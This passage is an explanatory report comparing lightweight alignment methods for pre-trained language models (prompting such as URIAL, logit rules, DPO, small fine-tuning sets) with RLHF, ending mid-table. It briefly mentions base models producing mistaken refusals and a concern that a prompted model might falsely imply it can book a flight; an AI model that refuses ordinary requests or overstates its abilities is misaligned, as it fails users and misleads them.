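# Lightweight Alignment of Pre-trained Language Models, Compared with Human-Labelled Training

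## What does a pre-trained model lack, and how do human labels supply it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a huge body of writing, mostly from the web. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. A base model has learned facts, languages, programming idioms and many styles of prose, but developers have not yet trained it to answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Language model researchers mostly use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do these things.

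In the usual approach, labelled training, people write good answers or judge which of two answers is better, and developers train the model further on these records. In this report, lightweight alignment means a group of methods that aim at the same behaviour with little or no new annotation and little prompt writing.

### A question put to a base model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares outputs from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 with those from InstructGPT, the same model after labelled training. One prompt asks, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. Another prompt shows a short program and asks what the list C in it is for. GPT-3 listed four multiple-choice options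 without choosing one. GPT-3 did answer a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, but it wrongly said that the cannonball bounces off because pumpkins are strong magnets.

The first two are reasonable continuations. On the web, a story assignment often appears in a list of assignments, and a question about a program often comes from an exam. But the examples exaggerate the contrast. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to show these behaviours, and they gave GPT-3 no opening text to prompt it to answer questions. They also note that GPT-3 answers the program question about half the time. So the base model can often do the task but doesn't do it consistently.

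### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes them, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for every token, the activation at that layer. From the last activation the model computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

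$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user can set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens and a high one spreads it out. At temperature 1, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.7.

The software then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, set out in their survey of ways to generate text:

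$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_k \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer already written. Changing the input text, the activations, the logits or the weights can change the answer. Labelled training changes the weights, which are the numbers set during training.

### Instruction tuning

The first stage of labelled training needs a collection of prompts, each with a good answer that a person has written. Developers continue training the base model on these pairs so as to minimise the loss that Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, give as

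$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the collection. Because the probability of an answer is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and each token of the human answer contributes separately. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training shifts the weights so that the surprising tokens become less surprising.

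This is the same loss used in pre-training, applied to different text. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, describes joining the prompt and answer with a separator and setting the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero. The model is therefore trained to write answers but not further questions, which is what GPT-3 wrote in the frog example.

Writing good answers is slow, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. Meta's team also checked 180 human-written answers against samples from their instruction-tuned model. The samples were often competitive, so the team put more of the annotation effort into comparisons between answers.

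### From comparisons to a reward

For Llama 2, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and had to choose the better one. The annotator also marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Developers cannot keep a person on hand for every answer that a model writes during training, so they fit a reward model to the comparisons. It is a copy of the language model with a new output layer, which gives a single number $r(x,y)$ in place of the token scores. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

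$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and if the rewards differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer has an 88% chance. The loss for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the winner and the loser. The loss falls as the reward model scores the winner further above the loser.

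Human preference labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy. Meta's safety reward model matched annotators on 94.3% of the safety pairs where they had marked one response as significantly better, but on only 55.3% of those where they saw almost no difference, which is close to guessing.

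### Reinforcement learning and the pull of the starting model

In the last stage of RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard algorithm has been PPO, proximal policy optimization. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it saw in training, and a model under pressure for reward will drift away from them. It may also collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The objective therefore contains a brake:

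$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the new model favours answers to which the starting model gave low probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model.

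This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The new probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the French prompt has only two possible continuations. The starting model writes the story with probability 0.2 and lists more assignments with probability 0.8. The reward model gives the story a reward of 2 and the list a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The story's weight becomes $0.2 \times e^2 = 1.48$ and the list's stays at $0.8 \times e^0 = 0.8$. These sum to 2.28, so the optimal model writes the story 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it writes the story 93% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$, 29%.

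At $\beta = 1$, a policy that always writes the story earns the full reward of 2, but subtracting its divergence of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ leaves a total of 0.39. The unchanged model scores 0.40. Writing the story 65% of the time scores 0.82, the highest of any mixture.

The optimum in the formula reweights the starting model's answers, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, although a small enough $\beta$ can make a very rare answer common. The formula also doesn't require new weights. A frozen model can produce the same behaviour if a procedure draws its answers from the reweighted distribution, or close to it. The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which has far too many terms to compute.

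In practice, developers approximate this procedure. For most versions of its chat model, Meta used a simpler method than PPO. It sampled several answers per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuned the model on it. Meta added PPO after this step only for the last version. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO but added a training term for ordinary pre-training text, because RLHF alone had lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard language tests. Labellers preferred the largest version of their model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with examples before the question.

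### Preference training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. A comparison between two answers to one prompt depends only on the difference of their rewards, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

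$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the winner's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the loser. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, makes the winner more probable relative to the starting model and the loser less so. It makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It needs no sampling during training, and on models of up to 6 billion parameters it did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares several successors to DPO, including SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. These methods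 simplify training but do not reduce the need for preference labels.

### How many labels, and whose

About forty contractors produced InstructGPT's labels. The training data held 12,725 prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 with rankings, and each ranked prompt yielded roughly ten ranked pairs on average. A year later Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, and added about 1.5 million comparisons from other datasets. However, the team set aside millions of third-party demonstrations because a smaller, cleaner set gave better results.

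Those figures are now out of date. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents a complete recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, whose Instruct model uses 2,152,112 prompts for instruction tuning, 259,922 for DPO and 171,950 for reinforcement learning. The preference labels come from models. For many pairs, nobody compares the answers. The answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters counts as the winner, and the answer from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion counts as the loser. A GPT model judges other pairs. The useful signal seems to be the difference between the two answers. In a test on a reasoning version of Olmo, further instruction tuning on the large model's answers lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on such answers, paired with the small model's, raised it to 72.9. The KL term is also no longer universal, as Olmo 3's reinforcement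 learning stage drops it with no harm that the team could see.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Amazon's recipe, which tunes a public base model on 9.01 million samples from 17 public datasets. Several of these datasets contain answers written by models such as DeepSeek-R1, and the team commissioned no new human annotation. The final stage is still called RLHF, but an automated judge supplies the preference reward.

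In an experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, an LLM judge replaces the human labeller. One model writes a conversation and two candidate replies. A second model reads both replies and votes 32 times, with their order shuffled, and the majority decides the label. This costs about one cent per pair, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human label. Banerjee and colleagues did not check these labels directly against human ones, but they did check the separate judge that scored their finished models. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, that judge agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. The sample is small and both annotators were authors, but the result suggests that an LLM judge agrees with a person almost as often as a second person does.

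### What "lightweight" means

If a large industrial recipe can do without new annotation, the absence of labellers cannot be what makes a method light. Rufus-Air's instruction tuning alone ran on 512 GPUs. Four separate questions give the word a usable meaning:

- How much new human judgement does the method add?
- Do the model's weights change?
- How much extra computation does each answer need?
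- What access does the method require: text, logits, activations or weights?

Giving each method a single label hides these differences. Wang and colleagues sort the techniques that act at generation time into prompting, changes to the model's internal state, and decoding, which covers how tokens are chosen from the logits. They list DLMA under prompting, although it uses contrasting prompts to make preference data and then trains the model on that data with DPO, which changes the model's weights.

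For the five main families of lightweight methods, typical answers look like this:

| Family | New human judgement | Weights change? | Extra computation per answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fixed prompt | A few instructions or example conversations | No | A longer input to process | Text |
| Self-evaluation during generation | A short written standard for judging | No | High: many drafts, each with a score | Text, usually logits too |
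| Edits to activations | Contrasting examples of the behaviour | Usually not | Very little | Activations |
| Guidance from an aligned model | None new, but the aligned model carries earlier labels | No | One or more extra models at every token | Logits of each model |
| Training on self-made labels | Written principles or a few starting examples | Yes | None once training is over | Weights |

People often have to choose a method based on their access to the model before they can consider quality. Someone who can reach a model only through a text interface can write a prompt, and can also ask the model to judge its own drafts, which takes many repeated calls. The other three families of methods are available mainly to people who run the model themselves.

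## Does alignment training teach new abilities or select among existing ones?

Labelled training could give a base model an ability that it lacked, such as multi-step arithmetic, or it could make the model use an existing ability more reliably, as with the program question that GPT-3 answered only about half the time. Lightweight methods depend mostly on the second effect. A page of instructions or a small change to the activations carries too little information to teach a model French or algebra, so the base model must already know them.

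The formula for the RLHF optimum only reweights answers that the starting model can already write. This doesn't settle the question, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in principle a base model can write anything, including a proof far beyond its usual level. The distinction between teaching and selecting depends on how improbable the good answers are at the start and how much information it takes to make them likely.

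### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the idea that alignment mainly selects among existing abilities the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that nearly everything a model knows and can do comes from pre-training, and that alignment only shows the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, alignment training picks out helpful replies from the many kinds of text a base model can write, such as exam papers, forum quarrels and encyclopedia entries. If the hypothesis is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

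To test this, the team collected 1,000 prompts with good answers, totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories. They wrote another 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They then fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on these examples, without preference training.

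Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% of the time against Google's Bard and 43% of the time against GPT-4. The other models date from April 2023. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

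A smaller experiment in the same paper may be better evidence. None of the 1,000 training examples contained a conversation longer than one exchange. In live chats, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 longer dialogues to the training data, the model failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to hold a conversation from scratch, so it probably had much of that ability already.

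Zhou and colleagues also found that training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve its scores, which ChatGPT assigned. Filtering the examples for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. They acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial models. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. The results match the hypothesis's prediction that a few examples will produce a good chat model, but they don't show that more examples would add nothing on other tasks.

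### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked directly at what alignment training changes. They had an aligned model, such as the chat version of Llama 2, answer a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then recorded the rank of the aligned model's next token among the base model's predictions.

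Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the aligned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8% of positions shifted. The tokens at these positions mostly convey style or caution, such as "Thank", "Here", "However", "sorry", "cannot", or the start of "Remember". Tokens that carry facts mostly don't shift. For a question about the smallest breed of dog, for example, the two models agreed on "Chihuahua" and on details such as its weight. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. Three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results, including two whose aligned version had only instruction tuning. Based on these results, the team built URIAL, a short prompt meant to replace alignment training.

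The test is limited because the base model always sees the aligned model's earlier words. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model only has to continue a helpful answer. Without those words, it might have begun with another question. So the 77.7% doesn't measure how much of the answer the base model would have written by itself. In an answer of 250 tokens, the shifted 7.8% is about 20 places where the aligned model chooses a token that the base model probably wouldn't have chosen, and each choice affects everything after it.

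Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got around this by having the base model generate most of the text. They used a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters and a version of it that they had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward came from checking the final answer and involved no human preferences. They compared the two models' top choices at every position and inserted the trained model's token where these differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model generated the rest by itself.

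The experiment used 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0% of them per attempt and the trained model solved 19.3%. With borrowed tokens, the base model solved 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model habitually does, raised its score to 13.2% with no other help.

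This is good evidence that the base model can carry out most of the reasoning, but the missing part isn't trivial. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word but inserted the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Power sampling, which favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, didn't improve the score on these problems. The trained model contributed roughly 250 of the about 6,200 tokens in a typical response, and the procedure has to run it at every step to find out where they belong.

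### Following instructions without instruction tuning

Changing only a few tokens can still be complicated. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves. Identifying the other 5% and working out what to play instead could be very hard. They therefore tried several crude ways of adapting a base model to see how little adaptation it needed to follow instructions.

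One of these, response tuning, trains the model only on the answers in LIMA's data, with every instruction deleted. Other models were trained on ordinary question-and-answer pairs from a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. An LLM judge compared each model's answers to general questions with those of the same base model after full instruction tuning on LIMA's data. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

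| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers only, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not tested |

Response tuning, which trains a model on answers alone, works because the base model can already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues gave models an instruction and two good answers, one written for that instruction and one for a different instruction. The Llama base model gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model therefore usually finds the right answer more likely than other answers, but it gives even higher probability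 to text that isn't an answer, such as a second question. Response tuning raises the probability of answers in general, and the right one then tends to become the most likely output.

The results from narrow tasks are more surprising. A model trained only on poems explained in prose how the US states got their names. A model trained only on arithmetic did the same, though such models often end their answers with four hash marks and a number, as in the arithmetic data. The chess-tuned models were the exception and wrote chess games whatever the question, perhaps because nearly all the games in the data open with the same few moves.

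For the last row of the table, the team left the base model's weights unchanged and added hand-written scores to its logits at every token. One rule makes the end token more likely as the answer grows longer. Another penalises any token that the answer already contains. The third shifts the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, for example by lowering "I", "We" and "should", which base models often use to begin mistaken refusals. Removing the end-token rule lowers the win rate from 24.4% to 10.4%, and removing either of the other two lowers it to about 15%.

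None of these rules depends on the question, so much of what separates a base model from an assistant must be simple. The resulting model is still a poor assistant. It loses about three in four comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues call only one of the three sample answers they print really good. Another possible explanation is that the base models' pre-training data contained instruction data, which many developers now include on purpose. The developers of this OLMo model had not intentionally included any, and its results are similar to Llama's.

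### Where more training keeps helping

LIMA and the experiments with response tuning both rely on someone's preference between open-ended answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with answers that can be checked. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples, up to about 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ as a power law:

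$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Each doubling of the data thus multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$, without the early plateau that LIMA's corollary suggests. The team also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's own training set. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the more accurate one 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%. The mathematics result is a serious problem for the earlier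 evidence because it shows that an LLM judge can prefer answers written in the style of an assistant even when they are wrong.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the model on 100 news events from after its pre-training data ended. They put the relevant event in the prompt and asked a question that needed one further step, such as who the father of a newly successful singer is. The base model got 34% right, while a version first trained on multi-step questions, none of them about recent news, got 71%. So the training had improved the model's use of new information in the prompt.

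In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) asked how deep in the network alignment's changes go. They froze a Llama 2 base model and trained only a correction to its output layer, the matrix that turns the last activation into logits, to try to match the chat version's next-token probabilities. They define superficial knowledge as what such a correction can capture. The correction can swap one token for another, but it can't change how the model combines information from different parts of the text.

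The corrected models fully matched the chat models on tests of harmful and toxic output. On average, they recovered only 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% of the gain on grade-school mathematics. In one problem about the cost of three kinds of pastry, the corrected model laid out the steps like the chat model and correctly found 204, 160 and 330 dollars, but added them up to 894. The chat model gave the correct total, 694. In these tests, shallow changes to the model were enough for refusal and tone, but arithmetic depended on deeper ones.

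Better accuracy doesn't prove that an ability is new, because training can also raise accuracy by making a hidden ability more reliable. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues formally that accuracy, loss and the number of examples needed do not cleanly distinguish teaching a new ability from drawing out an existing one. One rough check is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does this for 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%. However, the same paper found that much longer training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grading ignored formatting. It counts this as a modest real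 gain in reasoning.

Other researchers think training does more than select existing abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) traces activation patterns associated with reasoning. It finds that the core patterns that reinforcement learning strengthens already exist in the base model, but 13 others appear only during training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves small steps until the model can chain them into solutions it could not reach before. A hypothetical example shows why both sides can have good evidence. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each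 step some of the time, but a user would see the ability to solve the whole problem as new.

### Measuring alignment in bits

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well. This question has a numerical answer, and they use it to replace the question of whether an ability is new.

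They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, and these weights don't count towards its length, the complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

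Here $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems would presumably have to be very long without a model, since it would need to handle English, planning and arithmetic, but a few lines might be enough with a good model. A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if this conditional complexity is at most $b$ bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that a pre-trained model is adaptable to many useful and complex tasks with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide what counts as small or high, so they plot the best performance found at each program length.

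No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works gives an upper limit. The team wrote theirs in Python, didn't count standard software libraries, and counted the script plus any data or weights that it loads. The programs are of three kinds:

- A data program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs.
- A parameter program contains a small set of extra weights, trained beforehand, and attaches them to the model.
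- A prompt program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and places them before each question. URIAL falls under this heading.

Data and prompts are measured by their compressed size, with the model itself as the compressor. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Text that the model can largely predict therefore takes few bits, since it contains little information that is new to the model.

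The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score to 72.2%. The shortest programs on the curve are mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is a prompt, about 650 bits are left for its content. On translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

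Further gains require much longer programs. Raising the 32-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not do much better. The best medium-length programs contain training data, while the best programs at the greatest lengths contain weights.

Instruction following required the most information by one measure. All three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, which adds rules that software can check, such as using only lowercase letters or no commas. This fits poorly with the original wording of the hypothesis. Obeying format rules reliably took far more information than reaching a passable score in arithmetic, although it seems like an ability that should take little information to select. Still, a megabyte is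 tiny next to the terabytes of text used in pre-training, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the result in favour of the hypothesis.

Their definition also partly answers the critics. The finding that accuracy keeps rising with more examples is consistent with it, because a higher $\delta$ may need a larger $b$. They also adapted Olmo 3 through its output layer and got programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to call only that layer's changes superficial. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' observation that refusals transfer through the output layer more fully than arithmetic does.

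### What training adds, and what a prompt can carry

The same method helps show the effect of post-training, which is all the instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning done after pre-training. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pre-trained weights, the best program reached 67.6% but needed 5 million bits, and the best IFEval score needed 25 million. SmolLM3's GSM8K score kept rising until about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model.

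After post-training, increasing the program's length beyond 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference. Post-training had moved the information into the weights, so a short prompt was enough to elicit it. These models' post-training included the training data of both tests, which may explain some of the effect.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller update. The team started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers (26 bytes). The model's GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on written solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. The starting model was also already instruction-tuned, so the result is weak evidence about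 base models.

Post-training also raised the best score that any program reached with SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Either post-training taught the model something, or better programs exist for the base model that nobody has found. These scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The amount of information a prompt can hold is a rough guide to whether to prompt or train. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt carries at most 17,000 bits, and ordinary prose carries much less. The 17,000-bit limit is several times the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% in arithmetic, but only about 1/600 of what the base models needed for their best instruction following. A shorter program may exist, and a very long prompt can hold more, but on present evidence a short prompt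 should give a strong base model the manner of an assistant and access to skills it already shows in some of its samples. Exact compliance with detailed instructions and the final gains in reasoning accuracy are better reasons to train. Training also has to supply the information only once, after which every user can direct the model with a sentence or two.

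## Can a short fixed prompt make a base model act as an assistant?

The easiest way to change a base model's behaviour is to change the text that it continues. If that text shows several questions, each with a helpful answer, and ends with a new question, another helpful answer becomes a likely continuation. This method, called in-context alignment, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model samples its answer $y$ from $\pi(y \mid c, x)$, where $x$ is the user's question and $c$ is the text placed before it. Researchers have tried prompts ranging from a few hundred words to tens of thousands.

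### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic tried prompting a base model with 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of them wrote the conversations quickly, before they had built any tests, so they could not have fitted the prompt to the tests. Every turn begins with a label for the speaker, so after finishing an answer the model writes the label for the human's next turn, and the software ends the response there.

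The team tested base models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and counted a model as choosing the answer $a$ with the higher value of

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

This is how much more probable the answer becomes when the question $q$ comes before it. The prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models benefited more. They improved even on questions about harm, although the assistant never refuses anything in the 14 conversations. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, as measured by an automated detector, and the prompt reversed this trend.

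The prompt seemed to confuse small models. Their scores on Python programming tests fell, while those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models rose. Crowd workers who chatted with the models somewhat preferred the full prompt to a version with only one conversation. The comparison left out unprompted models because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format.

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to be enough. They worried that a prompted model only imitates an honest assistant. It might, for instance, imply that it can book a flight because helpful people in its training text can.

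### Examples chosen for each question

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) varies the prompt with the question. Han took 9,716 prompts from an open collection and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. For every new question, Han used a search model to find the most similar prompts and placed them and their answers before the question, with the closest match last. About nine examples fitted into 3,000 tokens.

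The test used LIMA's 300 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the opponent. The Llama 2 base model with 13 billion parameters won 11.4% of comparisons without examples and 78.4% with examples similar to each prompt. Meta's chat version of the same model won 84.1%. When Han used random examples instead, the base model still won 62.9%. So about three quarters of the gain came from including good answers of any kind.

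Retrieval also made the model's refusals unpredictable. Han asked for a brutal, swearing insult and sampled several responses. Some were polite refusals and others insulted the user. Two of the five most similar prompts in the collection were paired with refusals and three with ordinary replies, a mixture that Han suspects caused the inconsistency. A fixed prompt at least lets its writer choose which examples the model sees.

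### What the URIAL prompt contains

Lin and colleagues designed URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a prompt of 671 words, or 1,011 tokens, that is the same for every question.

The prompt opens with an instruction adapted from the one Meta supplies with Llama 2's chat models. The instruction introduces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant and describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest. It calls for well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, forbids harmful or false content, and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics. Three examples follow. Headings mark each question and answer, and rows of backticks enclose the text to show the model where an answer begins and ends.

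The questions in the examples are about the best way to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a suspect to confess without violating their rights, and common types of renewable energy. A list of five names would answer the energy question, but URIAL's answer begins with "Hello!" and restates the question, briefly explains each energy source in a numbered entry, and ends with a summary and an offer of further help. Lin and colleagues, who call this restyling, copied the structure from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and included the kinds of words that had shifted most when they compared base and aligned models token by token.

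The assistant refuses the torture question at some length. It says it is sorry to hear about the theft but can't help with the request, then suggests talking to someone trustworthy, recommends reporting any crime to the authorities, and adds that violence solves nothing. A bare "Sorry, I cannot answer this" would have been safe, but it would have shown the model a curt and unhelpful style. The detective question probably helps keep the model from refusing too readily, since it sounds risky but still gets a full answer about lawful methods.

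Because the prompt never changes, the software can process it once and reuse the stored activations for all later questions. Han's method has to process a new set of examples for each question.

### The first results

To test URIAL, Lin and colleagues assembled just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions from existing collections. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful or provocative ones for safety. Each score runs from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average of the six scores. A dash means the team did not report that combination.

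| Base model | Question in a bare template | URIAL, 1 example | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Developer's tuned version |
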